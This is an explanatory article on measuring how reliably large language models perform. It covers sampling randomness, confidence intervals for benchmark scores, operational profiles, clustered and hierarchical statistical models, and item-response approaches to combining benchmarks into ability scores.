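# Measuring and proving what large language models can do and how robust they are

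## What does it mean for a language model to do something reliably?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the program is good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Companies build products such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models. People use them to draft letters, write software and search documents. People also use them to act on their behalf, since a model with the right tools can edit files, send messages or issue refunds.

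In everyday speech, asking whether a language model does something reliably combines several questions: whether it can do the task at all, how often it succeeds, and whether it still succeeds when the request is reworded or when somebody is trying to make it fail. Older fields have methods for each of these. Statistics estimates a rate from a sample, software reliability engineering deals with the chance that a program runs without failure, and computer security studies deliberate attacks. A few questions can even be settled by mathematical proof.

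### Why the same request can succeed once and fail the next time

A model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support model has four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a clarifying question and 0.019 for denying the request.

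The software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to y_L, to an input x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

Most deployed models have this form, as *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes, so an input fixes a probability distribution over answers, some right and some wrong. The success probability of a task is the total probability of the right answers. If looking up the order is the only correct first step in the toy case, the model gets that step wrong about 36 times in 100 on the same request.

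A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. At temperature zero, the software takes the top-scoring token each time, so the same request should give the same answer.

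In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a model's scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may differ.

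*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one such case. When the small model Qwen3-8B ran a fixed prompt at temperature zero in a batch of eight, its output diverged at token 58 from the output it gave when the prompt ran alone, although three other batches matched the run-alone output exactly. A single prompt can't show how common the effect is, but the effect can be large enough to matter. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Engineers can remove this source of variation by fixing the order of the additions regardless of batch size, which makes answers repeatable but does not make wrong answers right. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this approach for one widely available serving system.

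An agent is a language model connected to tools by software that lets it act over many steps. At each step, the software reads the model's output as an action, carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Small differences can grow in this loop. One unlucky token may turn an order lookup into an escalation, so that every later step starts from a different situation. The agent's environment also varies. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draws does not keep a web page from changing or a database from timing out. Success or failure is a property of the whole run, including its side effects.

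### Estimating a success probability

The simplest statistical model of an attempt is the Bernoulli trial, a random event with two outcomes, like the toss of a weighted coin. The attempt succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. A tester can't observe p directly but can make n independent attempts and count the successes.

Suppose 80 of 100 attempts succeed. The natural estimate of p is 0.80, yet another hundred attempts might well have given 76 or 85 successes. The standard error measures the typical size of that wobble:

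standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

The usual 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.72 to 0.88. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if many testers repeated the experiment, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true p. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many attempts.

Another approach is Bayesian. The tester chooses a prior, a probability distribution expressing what they believe about p before seeing any results, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. For coin-like trials the Beta distribution makes this easy, because its two parameters behave like counts of successes and failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coin. A Beta(2,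 2) prior leans gently towards a fair coin. After 3 heads in 10 tosses it becomes Beta(5, 9), with a mean of 5/14, or 0.36, which is somewhat nearer to one half than the raw 0.30. A posterior allows direct statements such as "p is probably above 0.2", but two people with different priors will disagree when data are scarce. The paper's method, HIP-LLM, addresses this by repeating the calculation for a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of answers.

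### Two users, one model

A success probability belongs to one task, and nobody brings a model just one task. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the tasks and conditions that a system meets in use. Write π(x) for the share of task x in someone's use and p(x) for the model's success probability on it. The chance that the next task succeeds is the average of the second over the first:

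R(1, π) = sum over all tasks x of π(x) × p(x)

Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of requests to summarise a document and 60% of requests to repair faulty code. A librarian sends it nine summary requests for every repair request, and a programmer does the reverse.

| | Share of summaries | Share of repairs | Next task succeeds | Next ten all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.915 | 0.41 |
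| Programmer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.635 | 0.01 |

A test made up of equal numbers of both tasks would give the model 77.5%, a figure that describes neither person's experience.

The last column uses HIP-LLM's definition of reliability. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define R(n, π) as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks are independent draws from the profile π. If the success probabilities are known, this is R(1, π)ⁿ. If they are not, the calculation has to average over their posterior distribution. For example, a tester who initially considers all values of the success probability p equally likely and then sees ten successes out of ten should put the chance of ten more in a row at only 11/21, or about 52%.

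Real models show the same dependence on the mix. HIP-LLM tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on two reading tests. GPT-4o scored 0.909 on yes/no questions about short passages and 0.552 on multiple-choice questions from school examinations. Raising the weight on the harder test from 10% to 90% lowers its weighted average from 0.87 to 0.59. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.900 and 0.840, so the same change lowers its average by only five points, from 0.89 to 0.85. The mix matters in proportion to the gap between a model's scores. Even a five-point drop like Claude's reduces the chance of ten successes in a row from 33% to 19%.

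These profiles were illustrative and not measured from actual use. The definition also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones. An agent that carries memory or altered files from one task to the next breaks that assumption, and HIP-LLM excludes such agents.

### Testing to find faults and testing to support a claim

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) turns this arithmetic into a general argument about evaluation. Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, starts from the engineering standard that defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Each part of that definition has to be specified for a particular user, because users differ in their tasks and requirements. Passing a customer on to a human, for example, may count as good service in one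 company and as a failure in another. A score therefore describes reliability only if it specifies the users and conditions it applies to.

The idea of reliability as a probability is older than language models. Ordinary software does not wear out, and a program with a fault fails every time on an input that triggers it. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that probability is still needed because nobody knows which inputs trigger the remaining faults or which inputs the program will receive. This uncertainty would remain even if a language model's output were perfectly repeatable.

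For safety systems that act only when called upon, engineers express this as the probability of failure on demand, or PFD. Let P(x) be the probability of demand x in the operational profile, and let O(x) be 1 if the system's response to x is a dangerous failure and 0 if it is not. Then:

PFD = sum over all demands x of P(x) × O(x)

Littlewood and Strigini note that some nuclear protection systems must keep this figure to 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands. A program that fails on only three kinds of demand, which occur with probabilities 0.00005, 0.00003 and 0.00001, has a PFD of 0.00009 and just meets that requirement. In a plant where the first kind of demand is ten times as common, the same program would miss the requirement by a wide margin. With a language model, O(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1, because the same demand can succeed on one run and fail on another. If every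 failure counts, not only the dangerous ones, PFD is 1 − R(1, π).

Counting faults can therefore be very misleading. Zhao gives the example of a 1984 study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each surfaced on average only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these faults prevents 100/5,000, or 0.02, failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

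Zhao therefore separates two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for failures so that developers can fix them, and it rightly favours strange and difficult cases. Acceptance testing checks whether the evidence supports a stated claim about future use, so its cases must reflect that use. Many public benchmarks, the fixed question sets on which developers compare models, choose their cases more as debug testing does.

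Benchmark developers have good reason to choose hard questions, since easy ones do not separate strong models from each other. Zhao does not dismiss benchmarks either. A tester may deliberately over-sample tasks that a model is likely to fail and then weight the results by how often each task occurs in use, but no weighting can make up for tasks that the test leaves out.

In Zhao's example of an acceptance claim, a company will adopt a billing assistant only if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. Testing gives an estimate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%. The company should not accept the assistant on that evidence, though the true rate may well be below 2.5%.

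The profile is hard to know because privacy rules hide many records, rare tasks leave few records, and habits change. Repeated conversations about one incident are also not independent, so 2,000 of them may carry much less information than the standard error formula assumes. Zhao offers a research programme for these problems rather than a tested method, and leaves a full treatment of agents for later work. These limits do not undermine the central point, which assumes only that a model does better on some tasks than on others.

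### Average, chance variation and worst case

Reliability differs from capability, safety, security and robustness. Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, usually summarised by its average success. The model in the example above is capable of repairing code, but a programmer who needs ten good repairs in a row cannot rely on it. Safety concerns harm. An assistant that often gives up may be unreliable but harmless, and one that rarely fails may still do great damage when it does. Security concerns protection against people who mean to cause trouble. Robustness is how little performance falls when inputs or conditions change, and its meaning depends heavily on who or what changes them.

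The average over an operational profile measures how a model performs on the usual mix of tasks, but it can hide variation within a single task. A calculator that ignores spaces treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" alike, but a language model may answer one wording of a request correctly and an equivalent wording wrongly. Zhao calls performance under this kind of chance variation local probabilistic robustness, which is the probability of success on one task, averaged over the ways actual users would phrase it. Strong evidence shows that wording matters. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points for the older model LLaMA-2-13B between prompt formats with the same meaning. These gaps compare good formats with bad ones and do not measure how often users happen to choose a bad one.

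An attacker does not wait to happen upon it. Imagine a task with 1,000 equally common wordings, of which 999 always work and one always fails. Ordinary users see a success rate of 99.9%. Someone who wants the failure and can find that wording sees a success rate of zero, because the relevant quantity is no longer an average but a minimum:

worst-case success = the smallest p(x′) among all inputs x′ that the attacker can produce

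Sampling from ordinary use provides little information about worst-case performance, and attackers also change their choices in response to defences. Zhao therefore keeps security claims separate from reliability claims. A worst-case figure needs a threat model, just as a reliability figure needs an operational profile. The threat model specifies who might attack, what they want, what they can see and change, and how many attempts they have.

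## How precisely does a test score measure a success rate?

In most tests, a model answers many different questions once each. The arithmetic of repeated attempts still applies if the questions are a random sample from a large population of similar ones. A score of 80 out of 100 questions then has a standard error of 4 points, the same as for 80 successes in 100 attempts, which gives a margin of about 8 points either way. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI developers to treat tests as experiments and report standard errors, and much current practice follows that paper.

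A margin of 8 points is often wider than the gap between two competing models.

### Telling 80% from 83%

Suppose model A's true success rate is 80% and model B's is 83%, and each model answers its own random set of n questions. When two scores are independent, the variance of their difference (the square of its standard error) is the sum of their variances. Per question, this is:

V = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.301

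The standard error of the difference is √(V/n). By the usual 5% standard, a tester declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With about 1,300 questions per model, 1.96 standard errors come to exactly three points, but chance would then push the observed gap below that threshold in half of all experiments. To catch the difference in 80% of experiments, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

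n = 2.80² × V / gap² = 7.84 × 0.301 / 0.03² ≈ 2,600 questions per model

Statisticians call that 80% the power of the experiment.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison much cheaper. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. The variance becomes:

V = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

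If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, V falls to 0.151 and the tester needs about 1,300 questions. B alone is then right on about 9% of the questions and A alone on about 6%. On the rest, both are right or both are wrong.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the variance of a paired difference is close to the variance of one model's score alone, which is about half the variance of an unpaired difference.

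### Related questions

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests translate the same problem into several languages. Suppose 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and a model always gets all five questions in a group right or all five wrong. The test then contains only 20 independent results. At a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.16/20), or 8.9 points, more than twice the 4 points that the simple formula gives.

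Most real tests lie somewhere between full dependence and none. Miller's remedy, which comes from the social sciences, is the clustered standard error. It adds a term to the ordinary one:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs in both orders. A product is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average. If the answers within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests, in points:

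| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (school reading exams) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (arithmetic in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, correcting for clustering triples the standard error, so the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, the correction makes little difference. Testers have to do the calculation to know which case applies. The correction also covers only the groups they know about, and other sources of error can remain. For example, when a language model marks the answers, the score also depends on which model is used and how it is instructed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors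 were 53–70% too small for this reason.

### Small tests and extreme scores

The rule of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The approximation is poor when a test is small or a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that its success rate is certain to be 100%. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%.

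Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail by simulating 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Many newer tests have fewer than 100 questions because expert-written questions are expensive.

The Wilson interval repairs the approximation. The ordinary method calculates the standard error from the observed rate p̂, which is why it collapses at 100%. Wilson's method considers every possible true rate p and keeps those for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that p itself implies. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives the limits:

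[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which the observed score or better would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the observed score or worse would have that probability. After 20 correct answers out of 20, the lower limit is the solution of p²⁰ = 0.025, which is p = 0.832. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

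A Bayesian tester who starts with all success rates equally likely gets a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) posterior and reports its central 95%. The methods compare as follows, in percent:

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72.2–87.8 | 71.1–86.7 | 70.8–87.3 | 71.1–86.7 |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4–104.6 | 76.4–99.1 | 75.1–99.9 | 76.2–98.8 |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100 | 83.9–100 | 83.2–100 | 83.9–99.9 |

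In the simulations, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size. The main simulation favoured the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian method generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. There is little reason to use anything simpler than the Wilson interval for a single score, since it takes one line of code and needs no prior.

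The clustered standard error relies on a large sample, and on small tests with grouped questions it also gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage across sample sizes.

### What more runs can and cannot reduce

Testers often run an agent several times on each task. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) work out how much precision this adds.

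Let a test have M tasks with N runs of each, and let ρᵢ be the agent's success probability on task i. If the tasks stay fixed, only luck in the runs matters. The observed success rate on task i has variance ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)/N, and averaging over M independent tasks divides the typical value of this by M. Now let the tasks vary as well. If success probabilities across the whole population of tasks have variance τ², the average of M randomly chosen ones has variance τ²/M. The law of total variance allows the two parts to be added:

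variance of the mean score = (τ² + w/N) / M

In this formula, τ² is the variance between tasks, w is the population average of ρ(1 − ρ), and w/N is the average variance within tasks. More tasks shrink both parts, but more runs per task shrink only the second. Because τ² + w always equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the population's average success rate, the formula reduces to the ordinary one when each task is run once.

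Three agents that average 80% on a population of tasks can therefore have the same standard error after one run of 100 tasks and very different ones after ten:

| Agent | 1 run per task | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 4.0 points | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Half the variance between tasks, half within | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0 |

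A common mistake is to count every run as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each task 20 times. The mean was 48.3%, with a correct standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 results as independent gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. Running 400 different tasks once each would bring the standard error down to about 2.5 points with the same number of runs, which is a strong reason to write more tasks where possible.

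Extra runs help more in a paired comparison, because pairing cancels much of the variance between questions but none of the random variation between runs. Wang found that in paired comparisons, the variance between runs usually exceeds the variance from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of models that solve about half of the problems needs an observed gap of 11 points to reach the 5% threshold. Either pairing or averaging over many runs alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

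Some testers instead set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, which Miller advises against. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions of a true-or-false test. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the test cannot reduce it. Changing the temperature also means that the tester is measuring a differently configured model.

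Repeated runs also show where an agent fails. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training. Its average success rate on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those drops were small enough to be due to chance. Still, a customer who depends on one of those tasks could be worse off after an upgrade that improved the average.

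### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Whether τ² belongs in the calculation depends on which kind of accuracy the tester wants to measure. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on one fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is the success rate over the wider population that the questions represent. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy. Suppose an agent always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. One run is enough to show that its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalised accuracy remains uncertain by about 8 points either way. If a company will only ever need the agent to do those 100 tasks, benchmark accuracy is the right figure.

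The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made this distinction the basis of its guidance AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. They then compared simple averages with a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM. In a basic version of this model, the probability p that model m answers question i correctly follows:

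log(p / (1 − p)) = aₘ + bᵢ

aₘ measures the model's ability and bᵢ measures how easy the question is. The GLMM assumes that the bᵢ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates its standard deviation from the data. If aₘ = 1.39, the model has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (bᵢ = 0) and a 35% chance on a hard one with bᵢ = −2. Generalised accuracy is the average of p over the whole distribution of questions. If the standard deviation of the bᵢ is 2, this average is about 70%, because hard questions lower this model's chance of success more than easy ones raise it.

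NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. For generalised accuracy, which covers new questions of the same kind, dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n gave valid but wide intervals. Running each question several times narrowed them, and the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) narrowed them further while leaving the estimates much the same. For benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, the simple intervals were too wide because they included uncertainty about which questions were chosen. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a developer could truthfully report a lead on the benchmark that is only weak evidence of a lead on new questions.

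The statistical model also separates variance between questions from variance within them. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging logical arguments. On the table task, their results were more consistent across runs of the same question but varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore improve the precision of the table score less than that of the argument score.

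This precision depends on extra assumptions. The question effects must roughly follow the assumed bell curve, and the basic version also assumes that a question that is harder than average for one model is harder than average for all of them. If a model does unusually well on one kind of question, perhaps because similar questions were in its training data, the formula doesn't describe that model accurately. NIST limits its conclusion to well-specified GLMMs and recommends checking the assumptions. Such checks can also expose problems in the test itself. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models.

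All these formulas for generalised accuracy also treat the questions as random draws from a population, but benchmark developers usually choose them deliberately. The resulting interval applies only to questions like those on the test.

### Small, nested tests of agents

Tests of agents are often small because they are expensive. Solving one task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement. The results are also nested, with runs grouped within tasks and tasks within subject areas, and several agents attempt every task. The institute's *HiBayES* paper (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian relative of the GLMM for such data.

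HiBayES uses partial pooling, in which results in one area inform the estimate for another. Suppose an agent's success rates in many areas cluster around 50% and roughly follow a Beta(5, 5) distribution. In a new area it succeeds on 4 tasks out of 4. The raw estimate is 100%, but combining the four successes with the Beta distribution gives 9/14, or 64%. After 40 successes out of 40, the estimate would be 45/50, or 90%. The more data an area has, the less its estimate is pulled toward the group average. In HiBayES, the strength of this pull depends on the data as well as on a prior.

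On large tests this changes very little. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, HiBayES put the success rate on 1,257 coding questions at 47%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%, compared with 44% to 50% from the normal approximation. Luettgau and colleagues exaggerate the difference when they present the conventional error bars as much narrower than their own, because they plot one standard error for the conventional method and a 95% interval for theirs.

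The effect on the overall score is larger. Claude also scored 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions, and pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES weights each area equally, which puts its overall estimate midway between the two areas' scores. Neither weighting necessarily matches a particular user's operational profile.

The method is more useful on GAIA, a test of agents that use tools. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on 165 tasks, with ten runs per task and setting, and found that on most tasks a model succeeded every time or failed every time. A statistical model in which each task had its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, predicted these results better than one without that extra variation. Most of the variance was therefore between tasks, so the repeated runs added little precision to estimates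 of how the language models would do on new tasks.

The choice of prior matters most on small tests. Under the prior in the coding and reasoning example, areas were likely to differ by only a few percentage points, but the true gap was about 37. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the prior, but twenty might not have been. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a stated prior can at least be criticized, and they recommend simulating data from it to see whether the results look plausible. Their demonstrations use real models, whose true success rates nobody knows, so they cannot show whether the intervals have the right coverage. Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues are better evidence for this general approach.

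Under one of the HiBayES rules for comparing models, two models count as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky on small tests, because a model with only a handful of results has a very wide interval, which can easily contain the other model's even if their performance differs. A tester who wants to claim equivalence should first decide the largest difference that would be unimportant, then check whether the interval for the difference lies within that margin.

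### How many published rankings survive

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied standard statistical tests to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier and scored between 69.4% and 89.9%. Ranking nine models takes 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce nearly two false differences on average. Chandrahas corrected for this with Holm's method, which applies a stricter threshold to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others.

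Five of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other three gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have passed the 5% threshold if it had been the only comparison.

Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test would find at most three of the gaps doubtful. If pairing halved the variance, as Wang's measurements suggest it often does, all three would probably become significant. That result would still not account for clustering or for differences in how each developer ran the test.

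Smaller tests give less support for rankings. Wang points out that Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gave intervals of about 7 points either way on HumanEval, so by that method two models had to differ by about 10 points before the gap could be distinguished from chance. Many of the reported gaps were smaller. If developers published each model's result on every question, readers could run the paired test and settle many of these comparisons without asking the models new questions.

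## Can scores on many tests be turned into a measure of ability?

A model that scores 80% on an easy test may be weaker than one that scores 40% on a hard test. Comparing models is even harder when they have taken different tests, which often happens because developers drop a benchmark once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Item response theory, a family of statistical models long used in school and university testing, deals with both problems. It treats success on a question as depending on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty.

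### Ability, difficulty and slope

The two-parameter logistic formula gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's slope, which determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The mixed model in NIST's guidance has the same form, but with a single slope for all questions.

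For example, a model with ability 1 might answer two questions, each with a slope of 1.5. The easy question has difficulty −1, so a(θ − b) is 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the formula gives a success probability of 95%. The hard question has difficulty 2, so a(θ − b) is 1.5 × (−1) = −1.5, and the probability is 18%. A weaker model with ability 0 would have probabilities of 82% and 5%.

Questions with steep slopes separate models better. On a question with difficulty 0.5 and slope 1.5, these two models have chances of 68% and 32% of answering correctly. If the slope is only 0.5, the chances are 56% and 44%. A question with a wrong answer key often has a slope near or below zero, because able test-takers do no better on it than anyone else.

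Analysts estimate abilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so analysts choose the zero point by convention. They also choose the size of the unit by convention.

The formula also shows which questions are most informative. If p is a model's chance of success on a question, the question contributes a² × p × (1 − p) to the total information about the model's ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that total. With 100 questions of slope a = 1.5, the standard error is 0.13 if p is 50% on every question and 0.31 if p is 95%. The easier test would need more than five times as many questions to be equally precise. A benchmark on which the best models nearly always succeed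 is therefore poor for comparing them.

### Joining tests that few models share

Analysts can apply the formula to whole benchmarks, for example when models A and B took an old benchmark, and B and a newer model C took a harder one. They treat each score as a probability of success, p, and give each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. With a slope of 1, a model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty equals the log-odds of the score, ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, and 88% has about 2.

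| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% (predicted) |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |
| Model C | 95% (predicted) | 73% |

Model B is 2 units above model A on the old benchmark, and model C is 1 unit above B on the new one. C is therefore 3 units above A, although A and C have no test in common, and the formula gives the missing scores.

The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B's scores. If B had seen some of the old questions in training and scored 95% on them instead of 88%, its estimated lead over A would grow from 2 units to about 3, and C's from 3 to about 4. More shared models and benchmarks reduce the effect of such errors.

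Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks in this way in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which compares models over time. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho and colleagues. The index is not linked to any outside quantity. Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that this allows the index to include many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

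*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch soon found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. The lead can't be converted into a success rate on any particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

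### One ability or a profile of many

Giving each model a single ability score assumes, as NIST's basic mixed model does, that questions hard for one model are hard for the others too. This works badly when models have different strengths. Suppose one model has ability 2 in factual knowledge and 0 in reasoning, and another has the reverse. A test with equal amounts of both would place each model at about 1. For a purely factual question with difficulty 1 and slope 1.5, the single score predicts a 50% chance of a correct answer for both models, while separate abilities predict 82% for the first and 18% for the second.

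In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues rate every question on 18 scales for what it demands, including kinds of knowledge and reasoning, and profile a model by the level of demand it can meet on each scale. The ratings come from the question itself, so analysts can rate a question that no model has attempted. Across 15 models and 63 tasks, these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that used numerical summaries of the text or a fine-tuned language model. The advantage was greatest on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

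Zhou and colleagues' comparison supports rating the demands of questions, but it does not measure how much less accurate predictions from a single ability score would have been. Such a score cannot be used to predict whether a model will answer an unseen question correctly until someone estimates the question's difficulty, usually by having other models answer it.

Profiles also help explain changes in an overall score. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these areas, which are well suited to training by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. An index that weights them heavily can start rising faster even if progress in other areas hasn't accelerated.

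### Measuring ability in human time

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, also uses a single number for ability, but expresses it as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks on which the model's fitted success rate is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Using human time instead of estimated difficulty lets researchers predict success on a task that no model has tried.

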